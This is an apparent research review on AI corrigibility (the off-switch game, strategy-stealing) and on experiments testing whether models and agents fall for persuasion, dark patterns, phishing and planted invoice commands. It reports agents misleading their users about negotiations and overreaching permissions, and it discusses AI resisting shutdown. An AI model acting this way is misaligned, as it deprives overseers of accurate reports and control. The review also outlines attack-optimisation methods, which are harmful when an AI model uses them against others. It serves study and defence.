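Even if deferential systems are safe for their users, they might lose out to systems that defer to nobody. In 2019, Christiano gave a reason for optimism that he called the *strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from a game theory argument that the first player in certain symmetrical games cannot be at a disadvantage, because if the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

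Christiano's version concerns influence over the distant future. He assumed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain such influence, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain about as much *flexible influence*, meaning resources they can later use for whatever purpose they choose. Suppose humans and their aligned AI systems hold 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI holds 1%. The humans could split into 99 groups, each copying the unaligned AI's strategy, and expect to end up with about 99% of the influence. They could then take their time deciding how to use it.

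Dai objected that an AI with no human to protect or consult can pursue its goal directly. An AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect her mistakes, such as caring too little about the long term, and it may be unable to use a plan she cannot understand. Christiano answered that the user could give a broader instruction, telling the AI to acquire resources and make sure she stays in control of them. The AI would interpret this according to what she would want on reflection. A more capable AI could help judge which resources were worth having.

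Dai then pointed out that an AI acting on what its operator would want on reflection might conclude that she would want it to keep running, and resist when she tries to shut it down. It would then not be corrigible in the original sense. Christiano replied that the AI should also serve her wish to stay in control, again as she would understand it on reflection. Acting on her reflective preferences would make the AI more competitive and might protect her if she were deceived, but her safety would then depend on the AI being right about what she would think.

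Copying can also fail because the players have different things to lose, as Dai later showed with a small game. At most one of two players can win, and both may be ruined. Player B values his own win at 3 and everything else at 0. Player A also values her own win at 3, but she values B's win at 2 because she would rather lose than see both ruined. A moves first, and each player in turn can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives the presser a 60% chance of winning and otherwise ruins both. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. If A passes, B will press, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than the 1.5 he expects from passing. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to her. Pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so she surrenders. B wins because he is willing to risk ruin, and A would do worse by copying him.

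Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that if people had almost completely solved alignment, competition over long-run resources would be close to zero-sum, so copying would mostly work. He acknowledged that people might still need drastic defences, such as living in a sealed bunker and limiting their exposure to outside ideas. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has raised the further possibility that good values are themselves a handicap against systems that pursue growth and power for their own sake.

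If Dai is right, removing the human could make an AI more competitive but would not make it safer for anyone who depends on it. For example, a payments agent that never waits for the bookkeeper may outcompete a rival firm's slower agent, but it could still pay a thief.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine has reason to let a person stop it. In the model, a robot is considering an action but is unsure how much it would benefit a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, who knows what the action is worth to her.

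Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, the value of deferring to her is

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Defers to a perfect human | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
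| Defers to a human who errs 10% of the time | 6 − 1 | 5 |
| Defers to a human who errs 40% of the time | 6 − 4 | 2 |
| Defers to a human whom an attacker fully controls | 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 10 | −4 |

The robot should therefore defer as long as the human errs less than 40% of the time, which is how often the robot would be wrong if it acted at once. The same rule holds in this example for any confidence above one half, so a robot that is 95% sure the action is good should defer only to a human who errs less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value has reason to defer only if the human never errs.

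They also gave a case where deference would be foolish. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child cannot judge its driving.

"The Off-Switch Game" models a fallible human as more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. The chance that the human allows an action worth *U* is 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means a less reliable human. With β at 5, she wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 12% of the time, and one worth 1 about 45% of the time. An attacker who deceives her would aim for the opposite, causing mistakes where they do the most harm.

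Their general result covers this too. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the chance that the human allows the action, π′ is how quickly that chance rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. An attacker who controls the human makes her more likely to allow worse actions than better ones, so π′ is negative and the robot cannot gain by deferring. But the robot must know that an attacker is in control to recognize this. If it believes the human simply errs 10% of the time, it expects a value of 5 from deferring but gets −4.

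Deference can still be a good policy when there is a small risk of attack. Suppose an attacker controls the human 2% of the time, the invented figure from the bookkeeper's risk calculation, and she otherwise errs 10% of the time. Deferring is then worth 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 4 = 4.82, still far more than 2. But the game fixes the proposed action in advance, while a thief with the bookkeeper's login can choose a payment. If the thief can order an action that loses *L*, deferring is worth 4.9 − 0.02*L*. This falls below 2 once *L* exceeds 145, about fifteen times the loss in the original game. A spending limit that the operator's login alone cannot change would keep *L* down, which can make it reasonable to keep deferring to an operator whom attackers sometimes deceive.

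### When the AI is wrong about the values

All these calculations assume that the robot's uncertainty is justified. Suppose it is 95% sure that the action is good when the true probability is 60%. If the human errs 10% of the time, the robot will act at once and gain 2 on average, when deferring would have gained 5. The robot may also have learned the wrong idea of what counts as good. If the bookkeeper's assistant has concluded that she values prompt payment above everything, it will treat her attempt to stop a payment as a mistake. The argument therefore gives an AI the least reason to leave the off switch alone when the AI is confidently wrong, which is when the switch is most needed.

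Later work explores this weakness. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the need to balance the robot's uncertainty against the human's rationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, when the human is boundedly rational. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Carey that an agent with wrong initial beliefs about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even within the framework meant to prevent this. It also cites Milli and colleagues, who showed that an agent with a good model of imperfectly rational people's underlying preferences can serve them better by acting on those preferences than by obeying literally.

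Designers cannot solve the problem by making the AI as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that a more uncertain robot is easier to stop but less useful. The loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also noted that the human is the robot's only source of information in the game. If it had another source, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

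The model also leaves out the process that worried Dai. In the model, the human's values stay fixed while the robot waits, and the robot can influence her choice only by announcing its plan. A real assistant decides how to describe a payment to its user, and over several months its descriptions could change what the user is willing to approve.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Developers don't generally program language models with the explicit probabilities about human values that the game assumes. They can instead train deference directly, and *The Veto Variable* treats it as plausible that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown would produce stable corrigibility. Some developers also put this aim in writing. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces clauses written for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about not undermining the ability of "legitimate principals" to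 correct, retrain or shut down AI systems as their role allows. These clauses answer Armstrong's question in terms of a person's role. A thief with a stolen password has no legitimate role, although the model may be unable to tell. The rule also gives the model no reason to doubt the deceived bookkeeper, because her role is legitimate.

Other proposals differ over how much the AI should judge for itself. *Unconditional Corrigibility Is Dangerous* recommends that an AI accept a correction only if its original designers would have intended it had they been well enough informed. An AI that could apply this test reliably would resist a thief and perhaps a manipulated operator, but an AI with distorted values might use the test to reject the correction it needs. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Max Harms instead recommends that developers train AI to defer to human control as its only objective,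 since any other goal might give it a reason to resist. However, such an AI has no values of its own to make it question a harmful order from the person in control. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2026) asks which values an AI should have if its designers want to prove that it will accept correction.

Dai does not think anyone has solved the problems he raised. His *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) still lists distributional shift in humans and AI manipulation of people among the dangers he has tried to make clear to others. He admits to some hopelessness about getting the whole list across, and hopes future AI advisers might understand it. LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* index lists two posts from late 2025 about AI systems manipulating their users, though experiments are better evidence of how persuasive such systems are.

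### What the arguments can establish without data

An AI can protect its operator from her own mistakes only if it sometimes declines to do what she asks. To do that well, it needs some way to tell her mistakes from its own, and it might get that wrong. A more capable model can make fewer errors, but it still has to choose between following her and overruling her. Dai's argument is therefore sound as a warning that an AI that defers faithfully passes on human errors.

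The argument is much weaker as a reason to take people out of the loop. The off-switch game shows that a person who makes many mistakes may still be worth deferring to if her errors are less frequent or less harmful than the AI's. Removing her also would not correct any mistakes people made in choosing the AI's goals.

The importance of these arguments depends on their factual assumptions. Dai's comparison with machine learning makes it plausible that human judgement fails outside familiar conditions, but gives no estimate of how far those conditions extend. The break-even figure of 40% comes from invented payoffs. Applying the rule to a real firm would require measuring how often its operators are wrong when an attacker tries to deceive them, and how often the AI is wrong when it faces the same attacker alone.

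## Experiments on whether models fall for the tricks that work on people

If a bookkeeper's AI assistant is itself gullible, it will still be gullible without the bookkeeper. Researchers have tested models for this by trying to deceive them directly, with no operator involved, and some have also shown people the same material.

### Persuading a model to break its rules

The psychologist Robert Cialdini described seven reasons why people agree to requests. They defer to experts (authority), stay consistent with what they have already agreed to (commitment), and help people who praise them (liking) or have done them a favour (reciprocity). They also hurry when something is about to run out (scarcity), copy what others do (social proof) and favour members of their own group (unity).

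*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested such persuasion principles on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked the model for things it was meant to refuse, such as insulting the user. It complied with 33.3% of the plain requests and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) then ran a stricter version of the experiment in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They asked three newer models that reason before they answer (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) for help making six regulated substances. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone that left out the persuasion principle. Over 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

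| Principle | What the persuasive version changed | Control | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks, instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has already answered a milder request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has taken trouble on the model's behalf | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | A countdown to shutdown is running | 54% | 63% |
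| Social proof | Many other people are said to do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A sister asks, instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% |

Compliance rose for every principle on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so the control figures do not show how often these models help with drug synthesis in general. The increase was 16 percentage points, compared with 39 in 2025. But the new request was more serious than an insult, so the two studies can't show how much the models have improved.

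In these experiments the persuader is the user, whose requests a model normally follows. A criminal who writes to the bookkeeper's AI assistant is an outsider trying to get it to act against the bookkeeper. Tests of shopping and email agents are closer to this situation.

### Shopping agents

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, built a tool called ABxLab that rewrites each web page before an agent reads it. In more than 80,000 trials, they showed 17 models pairs of similar products from a mock online shop and told the models to put the better one in the basket. In some trials, ABxLab added a line under one product's title, for example that it was a best seller. Behavioural scientists call such a cue a *nudge*, because it steers a choice without removing any options.

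Ratings mattered most. A higher customer rating made 14 of the 17 models roughly 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to choose a product. A lower price had a significant effect of 15 to 34 points on 13 models. When the two products had equal ratings, many models relied on price instead, and Llama 4 Maverick became 93 points more likely to choose the cheaper one. When ratings and prices were both equal, nudges shifted most models' choices by 10 to 60 points. The strongest nudge was a claim that Wirecutter, a product-review site, had made the item its top pick.

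Thirty people chose between the same original pairs. A higher rating shifted their choices by 5 points, a lower price by 9.4 and a nudge by 9.9, but only the nudge's effect was statistically significant. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are often three to ten times as sensitive as people, or more. Their figures support this well for ratings but less well for nudges. On the original pairs, nine of the 17 models responded less to nudges than the people did. The 60-point effects come from pairs with matched ratings and prices, which no human participant saw.

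Choosing the cheaper or better-rated product is also sensible when the user has stated no preference. It becomes a weakness when an outsider can fake the rating. A seller who bought false reviews would have gained little from the average participant in this experiment, but would have nearly decided the purchase for an agent running o4 Mini, which was 81 points more likely to pick the higher-rated product.

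### Manipulative web pages

Many websites use *dark patterns*, page designs that trick visitors into choices they did not intend, such as a pre-ticked box for insurance. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) gave six agents 600 tasks on artificial websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. The tricks worked in 55% to 79% of the agents' attempts and in about a third of attempts by 200 human participants. Without the tricks, the agents completed nearly every task on the artificial websites, so those pages were not simply too difficult for them.

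*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, found no detectable overall difference between people and agents. The study inserted dark patterns into 55 live consumer websites while 29 people and five agents shopped there. People avoided 67.5% of the tricks, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%.

| Test | Measure | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues, artificial sites | Trick succeeded | 31.0% | 59.6–78.5% |
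| Cuvin and colleagues, real sites | Trick succeeded | 33.4% | 55.0–71.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Trick succeeded | 32.5% | 31.7–37.6% |
| Cherep and colleagues, original pairs | Shift caused by a nudge, in points | 9.9 | −4.0 to 37.2 |

The two dark-pattern studies got almost identical results from people, and both tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so their disagreement must come mostly from the pages or from the software that connects a model to its browser. Cuvin and colleagues generated their artificial pages with a program that used an agent's attempts to make the tricks harder, which could have biased those pages against agents. But their agents also did badly on real pages. Four of their six agents ran on simple software. The best performer used Browser Use, a more developed package that Guo and colleagues used for three of their five agents, but even it fell for more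 than half of the tricks. *SusBench* could also have missed a moderate difference between people and agents, because it tested only 29 people, most of them young and all frequent online shoppers. So it is uncertain whether the agents of 2025 were worse than people at resisting these tricks, but neither study found them reliably better.

### Phishing emails

Familiar phishing emails no longer fool the leading models. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave six email agents phishing messages from public collections. All six caught every message and complied with none of the requests.

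Tan and colleagues then had one model write new phishing emails, recorded how an agent responded, and used the results to revise the writer's instructions. They rejected emails that posed as system commands or told the agent to ignore its orders, so the attack had to work by persuasion alone. Four of the six agents did much worse on emails written with the revised instructions. Qwen3.7-Plus went from 0.12 with the original instructions to 0.95 with the revised ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed phishing, compliance and misclassified mail. Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 often failed to flag the emails but complied with fewer of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed little change. Claude Sonnet 5 caught every email and never complied, whichever of the six models' responses had been used to revise the instructions.

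Tan and colleagues also turned these results into general writing instructions and tested them on nine agents not used in the revisions. Four of the agents caught fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%. The batches were small, each attack was a single email, and the agents only chose actions and drafted replies, so no one lost anything.

The emails that worked tended to present the request as the next step in work already under way, such as a colleague asking for one last access code before a system change. Emails that stressed urgency or the sender's authority worked less often. With the general instructions, GPT-5.4 caught 25% of the emails and complied with 17%. When Tan and colleagues replaced the work-in-progress framing with authority and urgency, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both caught all of the emails and complied with none.

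A test by the security company Varonis seems to point the other way. According to The Next Web's *Researchers tricked an OpenClaw AI agent into leaking AWS keys*, Varonis connected an agent to a mailbox full of invented company data and ran it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, with both ordinary and strict security instructions. According to a summary of the four attacks by Paubox, which sells secure email to healthcare organisations, the agent blocked a malicious app and eventually recognised a fake gift-card page. But it emailed passwords and access keys to someone posing as a team leader with an emergency, and a full customer list to someone who claimed to need it for a presentation. It failed both times even under the strict instructions, which told it to verify identities.

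Varonis blamed urgency for overriding the check. That could be right, but showing it would require testing a calmer version of the same request, and the controlled comparison by Tan and colleagues suggests that urgency can make an email easier to catch. Both successful messages also resembled ordinary requests from colleagues. The bookkeeper's assistant may therefore be more at risk from a routine message that continues last week's correspondence about timber than from a frantic one about a frozen account.

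Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* reports that models which identify phishing sites almost perfectly when asked can still carry out the scam while working on a task. 1Password, the password manager company, tested six models on such tasks and gave them safety scores between 35% and 92%. Every model made at least one critical mistake, such as leaking a password. Giving the models a 1,200-word security guide cut the critical mistakes from 65 to 2. 1Password wrote both the guide and the test, which may explain why its written advice worked so much better than Varonis's.

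Older models were often fooled even by attacks that weren't tuned to them. *When Bots Take the Bait* tested five browser-agent packages, all running on GPT-4o, in settings such as job applications and surveys. Its deceptive pages succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, and more than 80% with some tactics, such as forging a trusted identity.

None of these phishing tests tried the same messages on people. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares its results with other studies, in which between 9% and 20% of people fell for simulated phishing. Its email agents failed more than 97% of the time under the worst standing instructions. This shows that whoever writes an agent's standing instructions can make it far easier to deceive, even if its operator never makes a mistake. The agents' failure rate can't be compared directly with the human rates, because the emails differed and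 the experiment searched for instructions that would make the agents fail.

### Weaknesses that people do not share

Commands hidden in an invoice as white text can fool an AI assistant, but a human bookkeeper never sees them. Newer models resist such commands much better. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, while the same attacks had often worked on GPT-4.1. A standard statistical estimate puts the true success rate against GPT-5.5 below about 0.3%, though only for attacks like those tested.

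GPT-5.4, a closely related model, complied with 17% of the general persuasive emails in *AgentPhishing*. The two tests used different tasks and models, so the comparison is rough. Still, the difference is what one would expect if developers have made more progress against planted commands than against plausible requests. A model can learn to ignore a command planted in an invoice because it is out of place there, but a supplier's request to change a delivery date or account number is normal in a bookkeeper's inbox, and most such requests are honest.

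Some other cues that sway models barely affect people, even though people can see them. In the ABxLab experiments, GPT-4.1 Nano was about 90 percentage points more likely to choose whichever product it viewed first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second by 35 points. For people, the effect of order was 4 points, which could have been chance.

More reasoning can also make an agent easier to manipulate. When Cuvin and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens per step, the success rate of dark patterns rose from 37.6% to 71.2%. In one task, the model with the lower limit closed a pop-up urging it to buy a certain air fryer, dismissed the message as marketing and bought a different one. With the higher limit, it also closed the pop-up, but later took the message as a possible sign that the product was worthwhile and bought it. More reasoning made no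 difference to OpenAI's o3.

Larger models also did worse. As Qwen-2.5-VL grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the share of tasks in which the tricks worked rose from 38.5% to 73.7%. Part of this increase may reflect greater competence at using websites, because the smallest version completed only 11.7% of its tasks, and an agent that gets lost early may never reach the trick. These models are from 2025, and Claude Sonnet 5's results in *AgentPhishing* show that a capable model is not necessarily easy to persuade.

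### Where the susceptibility comes from

Meincke and colleagues suspect that models learn their gullibility from human writing and human ratings. Cuvin and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for dark patterns, that they work because developers train agents to follow instructions and manipulative pages contain many instructions.

The two explanations make different predictions. If a model merely follows instructions, a bare command should work about as well as a persuasive one, and a cue that contains no instruction should have no effect. If it has learned human habits, such cues should affect it in roughly the same way they affect people.

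The unity prompts are a fairly clean test of the first prediction. The request is the same, but compliance rises from 23% when a stranger makes it to 45% when a sister does. Plain instruction-following does not explain that difference, but the model could still be making an inference about the situation. A famous chemist might seem to have a legitimate reason to ask about chemistry, and a conversation with a sister might read more like harmless fiction. The commitment prompts had the largest effect but are harder to interpret, because the model's earlier, helpful answer was still in the conversation. Since the model predicts each token from everything before it, it may have continued that pattern without any influence from social pressure.

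Evidence on the second prediction is mixed. In *DECEPTICON*, people fell most often for items secretly added to their basket and least often for false signs of popularity, which worked on 17.7% of people but 60% to 94% of the time on agents. Guo and colleagues found that people and agents were much more alike. Both avoided fewer than half of the preselected options, confusingly worded questions and hidden details.

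ABxLab gives another reason to think that models partly use nudges to fill gaps in their instructions. When Cherep and colleagues told the agents that the user distrusted expert recommendations, the effect of an expert's endorsement almost disappeared. When told that the user valued such advice, the agents followed it nearly every time. A person in the habit of deferring to experts would probably not drop it so completely on request. Instructions therefore also give the bookkeeper some control, because an assistant with a clear rule about new account numbers has less reason to follow the invoice.

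A more direct test would compare the same model at successive stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, most of it written by people, then on examples of good answers, and then often on human ratings. The likely source of the human pattern of susceptibility is the text if the pattern appears after the first stage, and the ratings if it appears only after the last. A model rarely refuses anything after the first stage, so researchers would learn little from counting how often a trick overcomes a refusal, but they could ask the model to choose between two products at every stage.

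*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) compared training stages by how well a model persuades people, rather than how easily it is persuaded. In the study, 835 participants read political texts written by a small model at different stages of training, or by comparison sources. Training on persuasive arguments made the model's texts more effective, and a further stage based on preferences between arguments had no detectable additional effect. The result does not show which stage makes a model easy to persuade, but researchers could use the same design to test this by making the model the target. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly why persuasion works on language models.

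### Many copies of one model

Whatever its source, a weakness in a model is present in every copy of it. Suppose 10,000 firms receive the same forged invoice, and each firm's bookkeeper has a 10% chance of paying it. If the bookkeepers decide independently, about 1,000 firms lose money. Now suppose all the firms use the same assistant, which always responds to a given invoice in the same way and is fooled by one forged invoice in ten. A forged invoice picked at random still fools 1,000 firms on average, but any single invoice fools either all of them or none. An attacker who subscribes to the assistant can try invoices on it until one works, then send that one to all 10,000 firms, and every firm will pay it.

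An attacker cannot rehearse on the bookkeeper in this way without alerting her. The revision process in *AgentPhishing* is such a rehearsal, and Tan and colleagues point out that anyone who can score responses from commercial models could run one. *When Bots Take the Bait* warns that a single crafted web page could cause thousands of identical unsafe actions, though its experiments did not measure this.

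Real copies are less uniform than the example assumes. The same agent can respond differently to the same page on different attempts, and firms give their assistants different instructions and permissions. An invoice that works in 60% of rehearsals might therefore fool about 6,000 of the firms, still six times as many as with independent bookkeepers. Using different models would limit the damage further, though a different supplier doesn't guarantee protection. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted emails tuned against five other models, but four of the nine agents that Tan and colleagues had never practised on fell for the general attack.

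Because customers use copies of the same model, a developer who retrains it can also protect all of them with one update, whereas an employer has to train each new bookkeeper separately. But the attacker can then subscribe to the updated version and practice on it again.

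## Experiments that add or remove the human

Testing a model alone shows how easily an outsider can fool it, but not whether a person working with it would have prevented or worsened the damage. Finding that out requires running the same task with and without the person. Several researchers have done this with negotiations, where the results are sums of money and easy to compare. Nobody in these negotiations was trying to steal anything, so the experiments measure what a person contributes in ordinary dealings, and adding an attacker would change each one differently.

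### A user who answers the agent's questions

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents bargain over matters such as the price of a bicycle, the division of $100 or an engineer's hourly rate. Their framework, PRESENT, covered 11,200 negotiations in seven games with eight models. In the basic version, neither agent had a user, and each received its side's preferences in its prompt. In the other version, one agent could consult a user in private and needed the user's consent to close a deal. The game, objectives and preferences were the same in both versions. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user in place of a real person.

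Pan and colleagues also tried two less active users. One answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The other participated fully in the opening consultation, then became passive.

| The user's part | Change in payout | Negotiations with misbehaviour towards the user | Negotiations with misbehaviour towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | – | Not possible | 2.6% |
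| Passive throughout | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Active at the start only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The average gain was 13.7%, but it varied widely between games. An active user raised the payout by about 36% in a simple haggle over one item, but made no clear difference in two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods. Doing well in those two games depends partly on finding a trade that suits both sides, not only on bargaining hard.

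The agent without a user already knew the preferences, so the user cannot have helped by revealing them. Pan and colleagues credit the user's substantive input, especially in the opening consultation. Some of it may have been encouragement to hold out, since agents with a user made an average of 5.0 offers instead of 2.9 and usually conceded in smaller steps. The user was also a second capable model offering advice. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, gained 19.0% from having a user, while Claude Sonnet 5 gained 1.7%, which could be chance. A real bookkeeper might bargain worse than GPT-5.6 Terra, or she might know things about a supplier that nobody had written down.

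The agents' misbehaviour towards the other side included misstating offers and inventing deadlines. Towards their own users, they mostly misreported how the negotiation was going. An agent with no user cannot mislead one, so comparing the 14.3% with zero would be unfair. The passive user is a better comparison, because that user brought no money and the agents still misled it in 8.6% of negotiations. In one of them, the agent promised to make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". The misbehaviour did not earn the agents anything. Its rate ranged from 1.6% of negotiations for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to the model that judged the transcripts.

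Users in PRESENT could not see what the two agents wrote to each other, so they gave or refused consent based on their own agent's account. An operator in that position can approve a bad deal even when no attacker is involved. A criminal negotiating on the other side would have a further reason to corrupt the account. A criminal with the user's password could impersonate the user, and might find the agent more forceful than expected. Agents with a user were much more likely to present a flexible preference as a fixed limit (17.4% of negotiations, against 2.9% without a user). One user described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Pan and colleagues did not test an impostor, but an agent that does this could turn an impostor's mild suggestion into a firm demand.

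### A person who edits good proposals

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested 243 human participants, who played in groups of three and traded coloured chips that were worth a different amount to each player. Each group played one game with an *advisor*, which recommended a move that the player could change, one with a *coach*, which commented on a move the player had drafted, and one with a *delegate*, which made a move that the player could not veto. All three ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the experiment varied only who had the final say. Players could ignore the AI on any turn and play by hand.

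Groups with access to the delegate collected 8.4 percentage points more of the maximum available gains than groups with no AI. The advisor added 0.6 points and the coach 2.6, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a "human filter". When players asked the advisor for a proposal, they changed it 29.4% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5% of players changed their own offer after hearing from the coach. Yet 44% of participants said they would choose the advisor for another game, and only 19% the delegate. Many who preferred the advisor liked keeping control.

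The delegate's advantage was statistically significant before a correction for testing three kinds of assistant (p = 0.033), but not after it (p = 0.10). The groups without AI came from an earlier study, so the experimenters did not randomly assign players to have an AI or not. The model also took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to consider what the advisor or coach had told them.

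The filter does not obviously explain the whole difference either. Completed trades that began with the AI were worth almost as much with the advisor (3.20) as with the delegate (3.29). Trades that players proposed by hand differed more, averaging 3.11 in delegate games and 2.68 in advisor games. Zhu and colleagues think the delegates' offers improved the market for everyone, but they acknowledge that strong players may have been more inclined to play by hand when the alternative was a delegate.

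The AI's proposals were usually good, so players who changed them usually did worse. If an attacker made some of the proposals, a habit of reducing large ones would still lose money on the honest proposals but would save money on the attacker's. The habit that hurt these players might therefore protect the bookkeeper's firm.

But stubbornness could also help the thief. Players with the coach kept their original decision to accept or reject an offer 96% of the time, even when the AI recommended the opposite. A warning from the bookkeeper's assistant may not change her mind once she has decided to pay a fake supplier. A specific warning, such as a note that the account number has changed, might be more persuasive than advice about trading chips.

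### Instructions from a person who then leaves

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra replaced the people in a negotiation with AI agents. Participants wrote instructions for agents that would buy and sell a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any agreement divided $4,000 between them. Participants could rehearse as often as they liked before submitting their instructions, and their bonus depended on how much their agents gained. Everyone had the same goal and the same facts about the car, and only the person writing the instructions varied. Other participants negotiated directly with each other on the same terms.

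The agents' results were at least as spread out as those of people negotiating directly, even though the agents had none of the nerves or impatience of the people who wrote their instructions. Those people's personal characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation, although the agents had no information about who they were. Embeddings, numerical representations of text, explained 63%, presumably because they captured how the instructions were worded. Better models made little difference.

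The user's gender and personality helped predict what an agent obtained, but sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between humans. Agents therefore do not simply reproduce how their users negotiate, because a person may write instructions that are firmer or vaguer than their own bargaining. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency", and they expect it to become a source of inequality.

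This is inheritance in the looser sense, because writing poor instructions is different from being easy to deceive. But it shows that a person can affect an agent's decisions after leaving, so an attacker could influence the agent by deceiving that person. If a false price guide convinces the person that the car is worth $19,000, they write that belief into the instructions and the agent acts on it in every negotiation.

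*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) also removed the differences between prompt authors, by running 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between AI agents whose prompts shared a common style. The cost of delay given to each agent accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gains, though that figure depends on the range of settings tested. The choice of model also mattered. When a model negotiated against itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. The weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did.

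With no operator in the negotiation, most of the division depended on a number that somebody had typed in beforehand. An attacker who could change that number would not have to deceive anyone during the negotiation. A firm could prevent the worst contracts by using ordinary software to check that each one is profitable, as Liang and Xu recommend for weaker models. But this check would not catch a setting that gave too much away in contracts that were still profitable.

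### People who supervise an agent that goes too far

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared rules that people write in advance with decisions they make as the agent works. The agents sometimes attempted *overreach*, meaning actions beyond what the task allowed. Some participants answered permission prompts, others used an automatic mode that still showed them some prompts, and the rest wrote a policy for what the agent could do. Among the first 94 participants, the written policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the permission prompts and 19 points less than the automatic mode. The policy group had only 16 people, so the gap with the permission prompts could plausibly be from 10 to 40 points. The agents completed the actions they were supposed to take about as often in every group.

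Moving the person from approving to configuring therefore made the agent less safe in this test, perhaps because it is hard to foresee every bad action when writing a rule. But approving was also unreliable, as participants approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions that permission prompts showed them. The rate was 46.1% in the automatic mode and 66.8% in the policy group, though the last figure is not directly comparable because each participant's own policy determined which actions led to a prompt.

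If the other invented figures in the bookkeeper's risk calculation stay the same, the chance of harm is 10% with no human, 8.5% with an approver who misses 66.8% of bad actions, and 5.9% with one who misses 40.3%. On these figures, even a mediocre approver reduces the risk.

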